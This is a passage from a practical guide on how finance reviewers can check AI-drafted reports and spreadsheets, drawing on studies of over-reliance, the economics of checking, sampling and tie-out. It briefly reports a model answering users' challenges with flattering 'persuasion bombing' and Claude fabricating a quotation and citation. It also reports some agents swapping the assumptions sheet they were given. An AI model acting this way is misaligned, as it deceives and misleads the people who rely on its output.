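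Some consultants did 18 tasks that suited GPT-4 well, all involved in creating a product and bringing it to market. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it and worked 25.1% faster. The quality of their work was more than 40% higher.

Other consultants worked on a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Solving it meant combining figures in a spreadsheet with what people had said in interviews. According to a summary of the paper, Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

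Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the consultants in each should have been about equally able. So, on average, about 19 in every 100 consultants who used GPT-4 gave a wrong answer but would have reached the correct one alone. This is strong evidence of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output that one would have rejected after checking it properly. The consultants analyse businesses for a living, and most of those who worked without GPT-4 solved the case.

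The case resembles variance commentary, which also combines figures from the ledger with explanations from managers. But the consultants were using AI to solve a problem, not reviewing a finished draft, so the percentages aren't detection rates. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might well solve this case. The same consultants would then do better with AI than without it. People may still behave the same way on the cases that a newer model gets wrong, and they can't easily tell in advance which cases those are.

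### Why reviewers accept wrong drafts

One likely reason reviewers miss errors is that AI drafts are polished. Readers can take clumsy writing or an untidy spreadsheet as a sign of careless work, but a fluent AI draft gives them no such sign. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* notes in its account of the consultants' experiment that some wrong AI answers look credible. In the pump maker's draft, for example, the revenue, gross profit and percentage above budget are all correct. A finance manager who checks those three figures against the ledger and the budget may come to trust the sentence around them, including "firm pricing", although the average price fell by £25.

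The consultants might have trusted GPT-4 because its answers read well, because it had been right before, or because they were in a hurry. We can't tell from their scores which of these reasons mattered, so it is hard to say how much difference polished writing makes on its own.

Asking the AI to defend its answer may make things worse. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which BCG consultants challenged a model's output when they thought it was wrong. The model responded with more persuasion, including flattery, which the researchers called "persuasion bombing". If the finance manager asks the AI whether demand was really strong, a confident reply adds no evidence unless it cites a record, such as a list of orders.

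People may also defer to a result because it came from AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. The researchers showed them a student's work with a deliberately wrong grade, telling some that a colleague had given it and others that an AI system had. Everything else was the same, so any difference in the teachers' corrections came from the stated source of the grade.

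Teachers corrected overly generous grades about equally often in both groups, but they were less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI. Professor Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology.

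The university reports that the AI label widened the "grading fairness gap" by 22%, but it doesn't give the correction rates behind that figure, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Finance staff may behave differently from teachers. If they share the habit, a reviewer might question an AI forecast that looks too optimistic but accept one that is too gloomy, because caution looks professional. Accepting an overly gloomy forecast can be expensive too, for instance if it leads the board to cancel a factory extension that the company needs.

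Checking also becomes less rewarding as errors become rarer, so a reviewer who has found nothing in 50 drafts may start to skim. Panko cites estimates that people make about twice as many errors under very low stress as under the ideal amount. Those estimates concern people carrying out a task, so they are only indirect evidence that reviewers miss more errors when the work is undemanding.

Skimming can even be a sensible choice for the reviewer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show this with a mathematical model of a worker who decides how much to hand to an AI and how carefully to check the result. The worker reasons correctly and has no bias towards AI. Some such workers still check less than their employer would want, because checking takes their own effort while most of the harm from an error falls on the employer.

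A simpler version of the idea shows how this can happen. Let *p* be the chance that a draft contains a serious error, *d* the chance that a check finds it, *L* the loss if the error escapes and *c* the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a check takes one hour and catches 60% of serious errors, and the reviewer spends ten hours on explanations and rework for each one that gets through. If 20% of drafts have a serious error, checking saves the reviewer an average of 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2 hours per draft, more than the hour it takes. If better AI reduces the share to 2%, checking saves only 0.12 hours, and a reviewer who considers only their own time will stop. But if each error that gets through harms the company as much as losing 100 hours of work, checking still saves the company the equivalent of 1.2 hours per draft and remains worthwhile.

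The formula also shows why two similar reviewers may behave very differently. With errors in 20% of drafts, a reviewer whose checks succeed 55% of the time saves 1.1 hours by checking, while one whose checks succeed 45% of the time saves 0.9 hours. The first therefore has a reason to check every draft, and the second has a reason to check none. The full model has similar thresholds, where a tiny difference in checking ability changes behaviour greatly. The model is theoretical, though, and real reviewers also care about their reputation and about doing the job well.

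Six experiments in Le and Kunz's *When humans stop thinking*, with 1,370 participants in total, give some support to the idea that accountability matters. In the first, participants worked for an imaginary marketing agency and reviewed four social media posts that an AI had written for a clothes shop. Two of the posts were wrong: one listed the shop as open around the clock, and the other offered free shipping on every order, when the client had set a minimum of $50. Some participants had to check thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. Others had to do only a basic check, and no manager would look at the result.

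Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, meaning they chose not to check. Each additional point of complacency raised the odds of accepting a wrong post by about 75% for one and 60% for the other, but made no clear difference for the two correct posts.

Another of the experiments, closer to financial commentary, had 160 retail employees review an AI summary of customer feedback. According to the summary, customers liked the choice of colours, but the reviews didn't mention colours. Employees with higher complacency scores were again more likely to accept the false statement, and years of retail experience made no significant difference to how complacent they were.

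These results are weaker than they first appear. The analysis used participants' ratings of how accountable they felt, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions they received. In the first experiment, those ratings and earlier experience with AI together explained only 7% of the variation in complacency. A shopkeeper's opening hours are also much easier to check than a cause of higher distribution costs.

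CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of more than 1,000 employed US adults said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. A résumé software company ran the survey, which covered workers in general, so the share in finance departments could be higher or lower.

### When reviewers reject sound AI work

A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake by rejecting AI work that is right. If the finance manager replaces a correct forecast with a worse guess, the board would have been better off without the review. Researchers call this tendency algorithm aversion. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) cite experiments by Commerford and colleagues from 2022 and 2024 that found it among auditors, who independently check companies' accounts. Huang, Xiao and Wang argue that reviewers should aim for the right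 final judgement, and that neither accepting nor resisting AI advice is a good aim in itself.

Experienced auditors may reject AI advice partly because it makes them feel outdated. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this in which auditors judged a discount rate that a company's managers had proposed for valuing an asset. A discount rate converts future income into a value today, and a small change in it can make an asset look much more valuable. The managers' rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist warned the auditors about it. The specialist had the same qualifications and gave the same warning in every version of the experiment, but had relied heavily on AI in some and less in others.

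Before seeing the advice, some auditors wrote about the importance of their weakest professional skills, which often included data analysis and IT. These auditors gave less weight to the warning when the specialist had relied heavily on AI, and considered the specialist less competent. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills showed no such effect. In a second experiment, auditors who had written about their strengths gave more weight to the AI-based advice than a neutral group did.

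Rejecting the AI-based advice here made the auditors less sceptical of the company's managers and more willing to accept the aggressive rate, although the rejection itself might look like healthy scepticism. Peecher and colleagues don't give the size of the effect in this account. The experiments tested only sound advice, so they can't show whether confident auditors would have been too quick to accept bad advice from an AI.

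The results for teachers and auditors seem to conflict, since the teachers trusted AI too much and the auditors too little. The difference might come from the task, the people or what the AI threatened. The teachers who deferred most were those comfortable with technology, while the auditors who resisted had just been thinking about skills they lacked. One finance department can have both kinds of people, so a general warning not to trust AI might help the first group but could make the second reject even more good work.

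### Remedies that researchers have tested

Researchers have tried several ways to make people check more carefully, but none of the experiments described here had finance staff review an AI-drafted variance report. The results are a reason to test these methods on such reports, but they don't prove the methods will work there.

One approach is to add friction, a deliberate obstacle that slows the reader down. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes an experiment by MIT and the consultancy Accenture in which 140 Accenture research staff wrote two executive summaries using text from ChatGPT. One group saw highlighting that marked correct passages, possible errors and omissions. A second saw highlighting only for errors and omissions, and a third saw none.

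Full highlighting helped people find more errors and omissions, but they took longer. Marking only errors and omissions seemed to give the best balance between detection and speed. Chakraborty's article in Fortune gives no figures for how much detection improved or how much longer people took. He is an executive at Accenture, which sponsors some of Fortune's events and newsletters.

The highlighting also came from a hypothetical tool. A finance team would need a real tool that could locate the errors, and its mistakes could mislead the reviewer. Panko cites an experiment in which students who used a grammar checker wrote essays with poorer grammar than students who didn't, often because they accepted its wrong suggestions. A reviewer may likewise treat a passage with no highlighting as safe.

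All three of Accenture's groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Chakraborty takes this as a sign that people still overestimated their ability to find errors. It might only mean that people relied on the highlighting and learned little from it. In either case, a team shouldn't expect people to keep checking well once the highlighting is gone.

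Another approach is to make reviewers answer for the result. Le and Kunz found that complacent people were less prone to accept wrong AI output when their employer judged them on the outcome rather than on following the procedure. For example, a controller who only has to tick "commentary reviewed" can do so without calling anyone to check it, but has more reason to call if they know the CFO will later compare the commentary with what happened. High workloads and complex tasks strengthened the link between low accountability and complacency, so accountability may achieve little if the controller has 20 minutes for a 40-page report.

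How people inspect a file also affects how many errors they find. Panko recommends several practices from software inspection, where companies have recorded their results for decades. Inspectors first learn what the program is supposed to do, which helps them notice omissions. They then work slowly, because they find fewer errors when they hurry, and for no more than about two hours at a time. They check the simple parts as well as the complicated ones. Long formulas are more likely to be wrong, but a spreadsheet usually has many more short ones, so most of its errors may be in those.

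Training and warnings have had mixed results. In the consultants' experiment, both groups with GPT-4 did worse than the group without it, even though one was given an introduction to writing prompts. Megalokonomou says that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is still developing a course for teachers based on this idea.

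A reviewer can also form an opinion before reading the AI's answer. The finance manager could write down why gross profit probably fell before opening the draft. Huang, Xiao and Wang propose a procedure for accountants that includes this step, links each AI statement to its source, and records the person's reasons for accepting or rejecting it. They haven't tested whether the procedure improves accountants' judgements. They warn that the first estimate may be wrong and that writing it down could make a person cling to it. If the finance manager writes "steel prices" and then reads "material inflation" in the draft, the match will seem to confirm the explanation, even though most of the fall came from the lower selling price.

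## Deciding what to check and how thoroughly

A finance manager who checked every statement in every AI draft would lose much of the time the AI saved. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including finance, for *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark. On a set of 220 tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. An expert who reviews every draft therefore spends at least 27% of the original time, even if the AI is instant and never wrong.

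Rejected drafts reduce the saving further. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, a task takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes on average, a saving of only 11%. By the same formula, the expert saves time only if more than 28% of the drafts are good enough. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so using it would have made the experts slower. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, points out that a rejected draft may need only a small repair. Depending on how much repair the rejected drafts need, GPT-5 would make the expert between 1.12 and 3.56 times as fast.

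Today's AI models are better than GPT-5, which moves the saving closer to its upper limit, but only faster review can raise that limit. The 109-minute review time may be too high for a monthly report, because it comes from experts grading a task for the first time. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the time spent reviewing a human preparer's work, which makes AI look worse, and the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes it look better.

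For *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function*, Permenter and Bindels (2026) surveyed 2,275 finance leaders on behalf of the research firm IDC, with sponsorship from the software company Sage. The leaders reported that verifying automated output took about 12.9 hours a week, though some may have answered for themselves and others for their whole team. They also said that working out how AI had reached its results took up about 26% of the time it saved.

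### Ranking the work by risk

A department with limited time can rank its outputs by how much an error would cost, whether the company could reverse the consequences, how new the task is, and how easily a reviewer can check it. The pump maker might compare four outputs like this:

| Output | Cost of an error | Can the company reverse it? | How new is the task? | How easy is it to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
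| Bank reconciliation | Usually low | Yes, with a correction | Routine | Easy, against the bank statement |
| Travel-cost commentary for managers | Low | Yes, next month | Routine | Fairly easy, by asking the team |
| Board commentary used to set prices | High | Only partly, once customers have the new prices | Routine, but the fall in price is unusual | Figures easy, causes harder |
| Cash forecast for a new loan | High | Not easily, after signing | New | Hard, since the result is months away |

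Materiality applies to explanations as well as amounts. A wrong reason for the fall in gross profit could lead the directors to cut prices again. Somebody also has to notice a mistake before the company can reverse it. The company can recover a duplicate payment to a supplier, for example, only if the reviewer or the supplier spots it.

A new task is riskier because the company has no record of how the AI performs on it, and staff may not have written down what they take for granted. Kyriba, which sells cash management software, sorts finance work by how often it occurs and its strategic importance. It would leave novel work, such as negotiating a new credit facility, to people.

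Reviewers can cover more outputs in an hour when each is easy to check. In interviews for the IDC study, Permenter and Bindels found that finance leaders seemed comfortable letting AI work alone on narrow tasks whose results were easy to inspect and reverse. However, doing easy checks shouldn't excuse a department from checking outputs where an error would be expensive. It makes sense to rank outputs first by the cost and reversibility of an error, then use the other two criteria to decide how much time each output needs.

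The same ranking works within a single report. If the finance manager has only an hour to check the pump maker's draft, the claim of "firm pricing" and the forecast of 11,664 pumps deserve most of it, because they affect the directors' decisions about prices and production.

### Full review, sampling and exceptions

In a full review, a person checks every draft before anyone uses it. This gives the reviewer a chance to find each error, so it suits a small number of important reports, such as the board commentary and the loan forecast. It works less well when there are too many drafts or when the drafts are nearly always right.

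According to IDC's *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), AI output is growing faster than people's capacity to review it, and human review at full scale is becoming "operationally unsustainable". The article gives no measurements, but a simple example illustrates the problem. A controller who spends 109 minutes on each draft can review about four in an eight-hour day. If an agent produces 20 in that time, the controller has to skim most of them or leave them unread.

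The warning about vigilance comes from IDC's *Who's watching the AI?* (2026), which draws on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. People who supervise an automated system seldom see it fail, so they get worse at recognising failures and lose skills they no longer practise. IDC gives the example of an airliner that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing 154 of the 155 people on board. The crew had come to rely on an automatic warning to tell them if the wing flaps were in the wrong position. A tripped circuit breaker had silenced the warning, and nobody checked the flaps by hand.

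The IDC article is about cybersecurity, so it doesn't show how quickly a controller's attention fades. But others expect the same problem in finance. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University says that "people just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks". A controller who signs off 200 almost identical branch reports may have formally reviewed them all without checking each one carefully.

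With sampling, the reviewer picks some reports at random and checks those thoroughly. Suppose the controller checks 20 of the 200 branch reports and always recognises an error. If 20 of the 200 are wrong, the sample has an 89% chance of including at least one. If only two are wrong, the chance is 19%. Sampling is a quick way to find out that errors are common, but it will often miss a rare error, even an expensive one. Errors in the other 180 reports also remain unless the sample results lead the controller to check more of them. Sampling suits work like the travel commentary, where a few missed errors do little harm.

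IDC's *The Financial Systems Architect* (2026) proposes replacing sampling with automated validation of everything. Software can compare every figure with the ledger, but a human reviewer still has to judge whether a fall in price explains a fall in profit.

In exceptions-only review, software applies a set of rules, passes the items that meet them and sends the rest to a person. In CFO Upside's *Can AI Keep Its Time-Saving Promise to CFOs?*, Alyona Mysko, founder of the software company Fuelfinance, argues that a team gains nothing if it goes from doing every line to checking every line. She says someone who used to check 3,000 rows might now check 10. Aaron Levine, CFO of the planning-software company Prophix, says his team reviews automated bank reconciliations in minutes. Both work for companies that sell this kind of software.

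Exceptions-only review misses errors that don't trigger a flag. Suppose the pump maker's software flags any cost more than 10% away from budget. The AI records a £20,000 repair bill in July instead of June, and costs in both months stay within 10% of budget. Nobody sees the mistake, although the profit for both months is wrong. Plausible errors are especially likely to get through because they look normal.

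The number of exceptions doesn't reveal this failure either. Prove AI, a software vendor, notes that the share of items a person reviewed doesn't show whether that share was right. If exceptions fall from 50 a month to 10, the AI may have improved, or its errors may have become harder for the rules to catch. To tell the difference, the controller can check a random sample of the items that passed. For bank reconciliations, reviewing the exceptions plus a small sample is probably better than reviewing either alone.

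### How long to check one draft

A department that reviews a draft also has to decide when to stop. Lijo models this choice mathematically, adapting a theory of search that B. O. Koopman wrote for the US Navy in the 1940s. The model measures everything in minutes of work. Here *c* is the cost of an error that the review misses, not the cost of a check as in the earlier formula.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
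|---|---|---:|
| *q* | Chance that a draft contains an error | 10% |
| *κ* (kappa) | Average time it takes to find an error that is there | 5 minutes |
| *R* | Time to repair an error found in review | 10 minutes |
| *c* | Cost of an error that escapes | 600 minutes |
| *V* | Time spent checking | The reviewer chooses |

Lijo assumes that a reviewer who checks for *V* minutes finds an existing error with probability

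1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*).

With *κ* at 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes and 63% of the remaining errors in the next five, for a total of 86%. The reviewer therefore finds fewer errors with each extra minute of checking.

Finding an error saves *c* − *R* = 590 minutes, because the company pays for a ten-minute repair instead of a ten-hour problem. At the start, a minute of checking is worth about *q* × (*c* − *R*)/*κ* = 0.10 × 590/5 = 11.8 minutes, so the reviewer should obviously begin. The value then falls as fewer errors remain to be found. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking saves only one minute of later work, which happens when the chance of an undiscovered error has dropped to

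*q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*) = 5/590 = 0.85%.

This is the break-even error rate. If a draft's chance of error is already below it, checking costs more than it saves. If the chance is higher, the best checking time is

*V** = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A draft that is wrong 10% of the time deserves 5 × ln(0.10/0.0085), or about 12 minutes.

The next table keeps the same costs and changes only the quality of the AI.

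| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

A better AI saves the reviewer time but doesn't change the share of escaped errors as long as checking is worthwhile. The reviewer always stops when the chance of an undiscovered error falls to 0.85%, which takes longer with a worse AI. Once the AI's own error rate is below 0.85%, checking is no longer worthwhile, and further improvements reduce the errors that reach the directors.

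If the reviewer instead kept spending 12.3 minutes on each draft after the error rate fell from 10% to 2%, only 0.17% of drafts would have an escaped error. According to the model, the extra eight minutes would cost more than they saved, but they might be worthwhile if the company has underestimated *c*.

Making drafts easier to check reduces both checking time and escaped errors. If the AI links each figure to its ledger entry and this halves *κ* to 2.5 minutes, the best checking time for the 10% draft falls from about 12 minutes to 8, and escaped errors fall by half, to 0.42%. A finance team may therefore gain more from better links to its records than from a slightly more accurate AI model.

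The answer also depends heavily on the stakes. If a missed error wastes only an hour, as it might in the travel commentary, the break-even rate rises to 5/50 = 10%. The reviewer can then skip checking a draft that would deserve 12 minutes at the higher stakes.

### What the checking model leaves out

The model's most doubtful assumption may be that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. Reading a report for longer won't expose a false explanation if only the warehouse manager knows the real one. In the example, a reviewer finds about 92% of errors in 12 minutes of checking, well above the detection rates in the experiments described earlier.

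Suppose instead that 40% of errors are impossible to find with the check the reviewer is using. If the AI's error rate is 10%, then 4% of drafts contain an error the reviewer can't find, and another 0.85% contain one the reviewer could have found but didn't. If the error rate falls to 2%, the total drops from 4.85% to 1.65%. In this case, a better AI reduces escaped errors even while checking is worthwhile. Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers but none on people, and has not tested the prediction that escaped errors stay level.

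Lijo's formula also allows for only one important error per draft. A board report could easily contain three, and a reviewer who finds one may feel the review is finished. The formula suits a single figure or paragraph better than a 40-page report.

The reviewer also has to know the error rate, which is hard to establish because it depends on the standard of review. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up doctors' consultations, found that the share of notes with a flagged error went from 28% to 97% when only that standard changed. In finance, too, one controller might count "firm pricing" as an error and another might call it loose wording.

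When a team is unsure of the AI's error rate, it is safer to guess too high than too low. If the pump maker's AI is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer believes it is wrong 1% of the time, they will check for less than a minute and think they have saved about 12 minutes. But 8.5% of drafts will have an escaped error instead of 0.85%, and once those errors are counted, the company loses a net 33.5 minutes per draft. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake and thinks the AI is wrong ten times as often as it is wastes about seven minutes.

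### When review can stop

A team can safely stop reviewing only if it has evidence that the AI's error rate is below the break-even rate. If 1% of drafts contained errors, auditors who thoroughly checked 100 drafts would still find no errors 37% of the time, so 100 clean drafts are weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. At the same error rate, they would find no errors in 300 drafts only 5% of the time, so after 300 clean drafts the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

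In general, *n* clean, independent audits put the error rate below about 3/*n*. The pump maker needs about 352 clean drafts to show that its rate is below 0.85%, which would take almost three years at ten reports a month. For work where an escaped error wastes only an hour, 29 clean drafts are enough. The rule lets a team drop review fairly quickly for frequent work where errors do little harm, but infrequent reports where errors are expensive may never qualify.

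If the audits detect only 60% of errors, the team needs about 590 clean results to reach the same conclusion.

IDC's conditions for letting an AI work alone include a large number of real transactions and no serious corrections by people. IDC treats a steady fall in the correction rate as the best sign that the AI is ready. But corrections also fall when reviewers stop looking carefully, which IDC warns about in its other article. A team should count only thoroughly audited drafts, since a draft that passed an ordinary review may still be wrong.

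### One wrong definition in every report

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the drafts are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. AI drafts often break this assumption because they share instructions, definitions and data.

Suppose the pump maker's agent counts pumps as revenue when customers order them, although the company's policy is to wait for delivery. The agent uses this wrong definition in reports for 400 customers. A reviewer picks 352 of the reports at random, traces each revenue figure to the order book, and finds that every figure matches. By the 3/*n* rule, fewer than 0.85% of the reports should be wrong, but all 400 are.

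Sampling more reports wouldn't have helped, because the reviewer repeated the same inadequate check each time. Comparing even one report with the delivery records would probably have exposed the problem. A similar problem arises when an error affects only some of the drafts. If 352 reports come from 12 monthly runs, and any error in a run affects all its reports, the team has only 12 independent trials. Even if all 12 are clean, the error rate could still be as high as about 22%.

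A better plan is to review the shared parts separately and in full. The finance manager can check the definition of revenue, the spreadsheet template and the instructions to the agent once, with the people who know what they should be. The manager can then sample the reports for errors that vary from one report to another, such as a mistyped amount.

That check is valid only until something changes. A new accounting system, product line or version of the AI can introduce errors that none of the earlier drafts could have had. Developers now replace their leading models every few months, so a team that needs three years to collect 352 clean drafts will rarely finish before the model changes. After each change, the team should restart the count and review the first few reports in full, including the definitions.

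## Checking the figures, the formulas and the structure

The finance manager checks the numbers in the pump maker's draft before asking anyone about the reasons behind them. There is little point in calling the warehouse about a jump in distribution costs if the AI copied the wrong figure. The check has six steps:

1. Ask for a draft with sources, live formulas and a list of assumptions.
2. Tie out the figures to the records.
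3. Recompute the totals and ratios.
4. Reconcile the income statement, balance sheet and cash-flow statement.
5. Inspect the workbook.
6. Change an input and see what moves.

The best professional reference is a 13-item checklist from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). ICAEW's *How to identify AI errors in financial models* (2026) draws on advice from Ian Schnoor, who runs the Financial Modeling Institute, which accredits financial modellers. Schnoor thinks AI tools first became able to build strong models in February 2026, but he would still treat every model they build as a draft. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about audit workpapers, the files in which auditors record their tests. AI agents completed much of the work faster than auditors, but their output needed professional review before anyone could use it.

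An older guide, ICAEW's *Intro to financial modelling part 14*, recommends reviewing a model by following a process instead of a checklist. The table therefore groups the 13 items under the six steps.

| Step | Items from ICAEW's checklist |
|---|---|
| 1. Checkable draft | All core sections are present; inputs look different from outputs |
| 2. Tie-out | None |
| 3. Recomputation | Depreciation is reasonable |
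| 4. Reconciliation | The balance sheet balances without a plug; debt schedules are complete and debt never goes negative by mistake; no major asset or liability is negative without a reason |
| 5. Inspection | Hidden sheets, rows and columns; external links; hard-coded numbers inside formulas; formulas that change across periods; overlong formulas |
| 6. Changing an input | Forecasts respect capacity limits; built-in checks work in every period |

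No item on ICAEW's list covers tracing figures to their source records. ICAEW wrote the list for financial models, which are mostly forecasts, so a reviewer of actual results has to add that step.

### Start with a checkable draft

A reviewer can check a draft efficiently if it gives the source record, account and period for every figure. The pump maker's draft might give the source of its distribution costs as "ledger account 6200, July to September" and label the 8% growth in volume "assumption, no source". The finance manager can then see that nobody has yet supported the growth forecast.

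The workbook also needs live formulas. In *MBABench* (2026), the predecessor of the spreadsheet benchmark described earlier, some agents delivered well-formatted workbooks whose model sheets held only text labels and typed numbers. Others replaced the assumptions sheet they were given with their own, which made it harder to compare their work with the correct solutions.

It is better to ask for formulas at the start than to add them later. FM magazine's *Financial modelling with AI*, written before the improvement that Schnoor describes, reports that AI tools often gave typed numbers rather than formulas at first. When users then asked for the formulas, these often produced different numbers from the typed ones.

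Showing the steps of the work can also help. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent for Excel that pauses after each important step and shows the formula and the data range it used. Sixteen people tried both this agent and an ordinary one. With the agent that pauses, they caught errors that the researchers believe they would have missed in a finished sheet. Users of an earlier prototype had said that clicking on cells to see their formulas was impractical across a large range. The samples were small, and this kind of checking is open to the analyst who works with the AI but not to a finance manager who receives only the finished report.

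A checkable draft shows which figures have no source, but the sources it lists may not be real, so the reviewer has to open them. In *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, Grossman and Hsu (2026) asked Claude why one of its model versions had disappeared from the Excel add-in. Claude answered with a quotation it attributed to a technology website. When they couldn't find the quotation and asked about it, Claude admitted that it had made up both the words and the citation.

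### Tie out the figures

Tie-out means more than finding the same number in the ledger. For each figure, the reviewer makes five comparisons:

- **Entity:** does the record belong to this company, or to a sister company in the same group?
- **Period:** does it cover the same months?
- **Unit:** is it in pounds, thousands or millions?
- **Sign:** is it a cost or a refund?
- **Definition:** does it include the same things?

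The pump maker's quarter runs from July to September. The income statement in the draft's workbook gives distribution costs of £0.45m. The finance manager opens the ledger account and finds £0.45m in the "year to date" column, which covers the nine months from January. The column for the quarter shows £0.15m.

| £m | Draft | Ledger, July to September |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gross profit | 1.782 | 1.782 |
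| Distribution costs | 0.450 | 0.150 |
| Other overheads | 1.432 | 1.432 |
| Profit or loss | −0.100 | 0.200 |

The error turns a profit of £0.20m into a loss of £0.10m, which could easily change what the directors decide. A reviewer who searched the ledger for "450,000" would have found a match and accepted the figure. It is safer to look up the account and period first, and then read the amount.

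Assumptions and other inputs need the same treatment, even when the AI has only copied them from a document. Grossman and Hsu gave Claude five business problems whose correct answers they already knew, and it built a correct spreadsheet model for each. But in the longest problem, it changed one of about 100 data values. The error altered the result only in the sixth significant digit, so it didn't affect the business decision. A similar change to an interest rate or a price could have made a large difference, and the formulas would still have looked correct.

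A spreadsheet can do the tedious work of checking 100 inputs. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, recommends an old data-processing method in which people enter the data twice and compare the two versions. The finance manager can paste the original data beside the workbook's inputs and subtract one from the other. Any nonzero result means a value has changed.

Tie-out misses anything the draft leaves out, because there is no figure to trace. To look for omissions, the reviewer can also pick large accounts from the ledger and look for them in the report. Neither check will catch an error in the ledger itself, such as a carrier's invoice that nobody has entered yet.

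### Recompute totals and ratios

The reviewer then redoes the arithmetic from the figures just checked against their sources, without using the workbook's subtotals. In the pump maker's draft, revenue of £5.13m is indeed 2.6% above the budget of £5.00m, and 10,800 pumps plus 8% is 11,664. The finance manager can also calculate ratios that the draft omits. Gross profit was about 35% of revenue, compared with 40% in the budget, which is a reason to look harder at the claim of "firm pricing".

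A total can be correct even when the figures that add up to it are wrong. Poeltl and colleagues give the example of a cost of $100 a day, which comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. An agent that divides the year's $36,500 into twelve equal parts gets $3,041.67 for each month, which is wrong for all twelve. The reviewer should therefore recompute at least one month as well as the annual total.

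ICAEW's list includes an item on depreciation, which spreads the cost of an asset over the years the company uses it. If the pump maker buys a machine for £200,000 and expects it to last ten years, it records a cost of £20,000 a year. The cost should stop after the tenth year. If the formula continues into the eleventh, it will value the machine at minus £20,000 and make profit too low.

Recomputation would not have found the nine-month distribution cost. The draft's loss of £0.10m follows correctly from the wrong figure.

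Many people do less than this and only check whether the results seem reasonable. Panko compares that habit to drinking whiskey for a cold, a popular remedy that doesn't work. He still thinks it is worth doing, because it is quick and sometimes finds an error, but says a reviewer shouldn't stop there.

### Reconcile the three statements

Figures for future months have no ledger entries to trace, so the reviewer has to test them against one another, using the connections between the three financial statements. Profit increases the owners' equity (their share of the company) unless they take money out. The closing cash in the cash-flow statement must equal the cash on the balance sheet. According to the Financial Modeling Institute's *Checking and Reviewing a Financial Model* (2023), every change on the balance sheet should appear in the cash-flow statement, and every line of the cash-flow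 statement should appear on the balance sheet.

The pump maker's workbook also contains a forecast for the next quarter. As sales grow, customers owe the company more and the company holds more stock, which both use up cash.

| £m | Start of quarter | End of quarter, in the draft | Effect in the draft's cash-flow statement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cash | 0.60 | 0.52 | |
| Owed by customers | 2.10 | 2.42 | −0.32 |
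| Stock | 1.50 | 1.60 | −0.10 |
| Equipment | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| **Total assets** | **7.20** | **7.54** | |
| Owed to suppliers | 1.10 | 1.16 | +0.06 |
| Bank loan | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Other liabilities | 0.30 | 0.36 | No entry |
| Owners' equity | 3.80 | 4.02 | +0.22 |
| **Total liabilities and equity** | **7.20** | **7.54** | |

The draft shows closing cash of £0.52m, but the cash-flow statement adds up to an outflow of £0.14m, which would reduce opening cash of £0.60m to £0.46m. A reviewer who checked only the balance sheet totals would miss this discrepancy because the balance sheet balances.

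The completeness rule shows where the missing £0.06m went. Other liabilities rise by exactly that amount, but the cash-flow statement has no matching entry and the list of assumptions doesn't mention any new debt. The increase is a plug, a figure inserted to make the balance sheet balance. If the bank requires the company to keep at least £0.50m in cash, the plug hides that the company is about to break the terms of its loan.

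Reconciliation also gives the reviewer a second chance to find the nine-month distribution cost. Owners' equity in the ledger rose by £0.20m between July and September, which doesn't fit a loss of £0.10m.

The plug would have passed this check if the AI had also added a line for £0.06m of "other liabilities" to the cash-flow statement. The outflow would have been £0.08m, closing cash £0.52m, and all three statements would have agreed. The finance manager could then have found the problem only by asking who the company would owe the money to.

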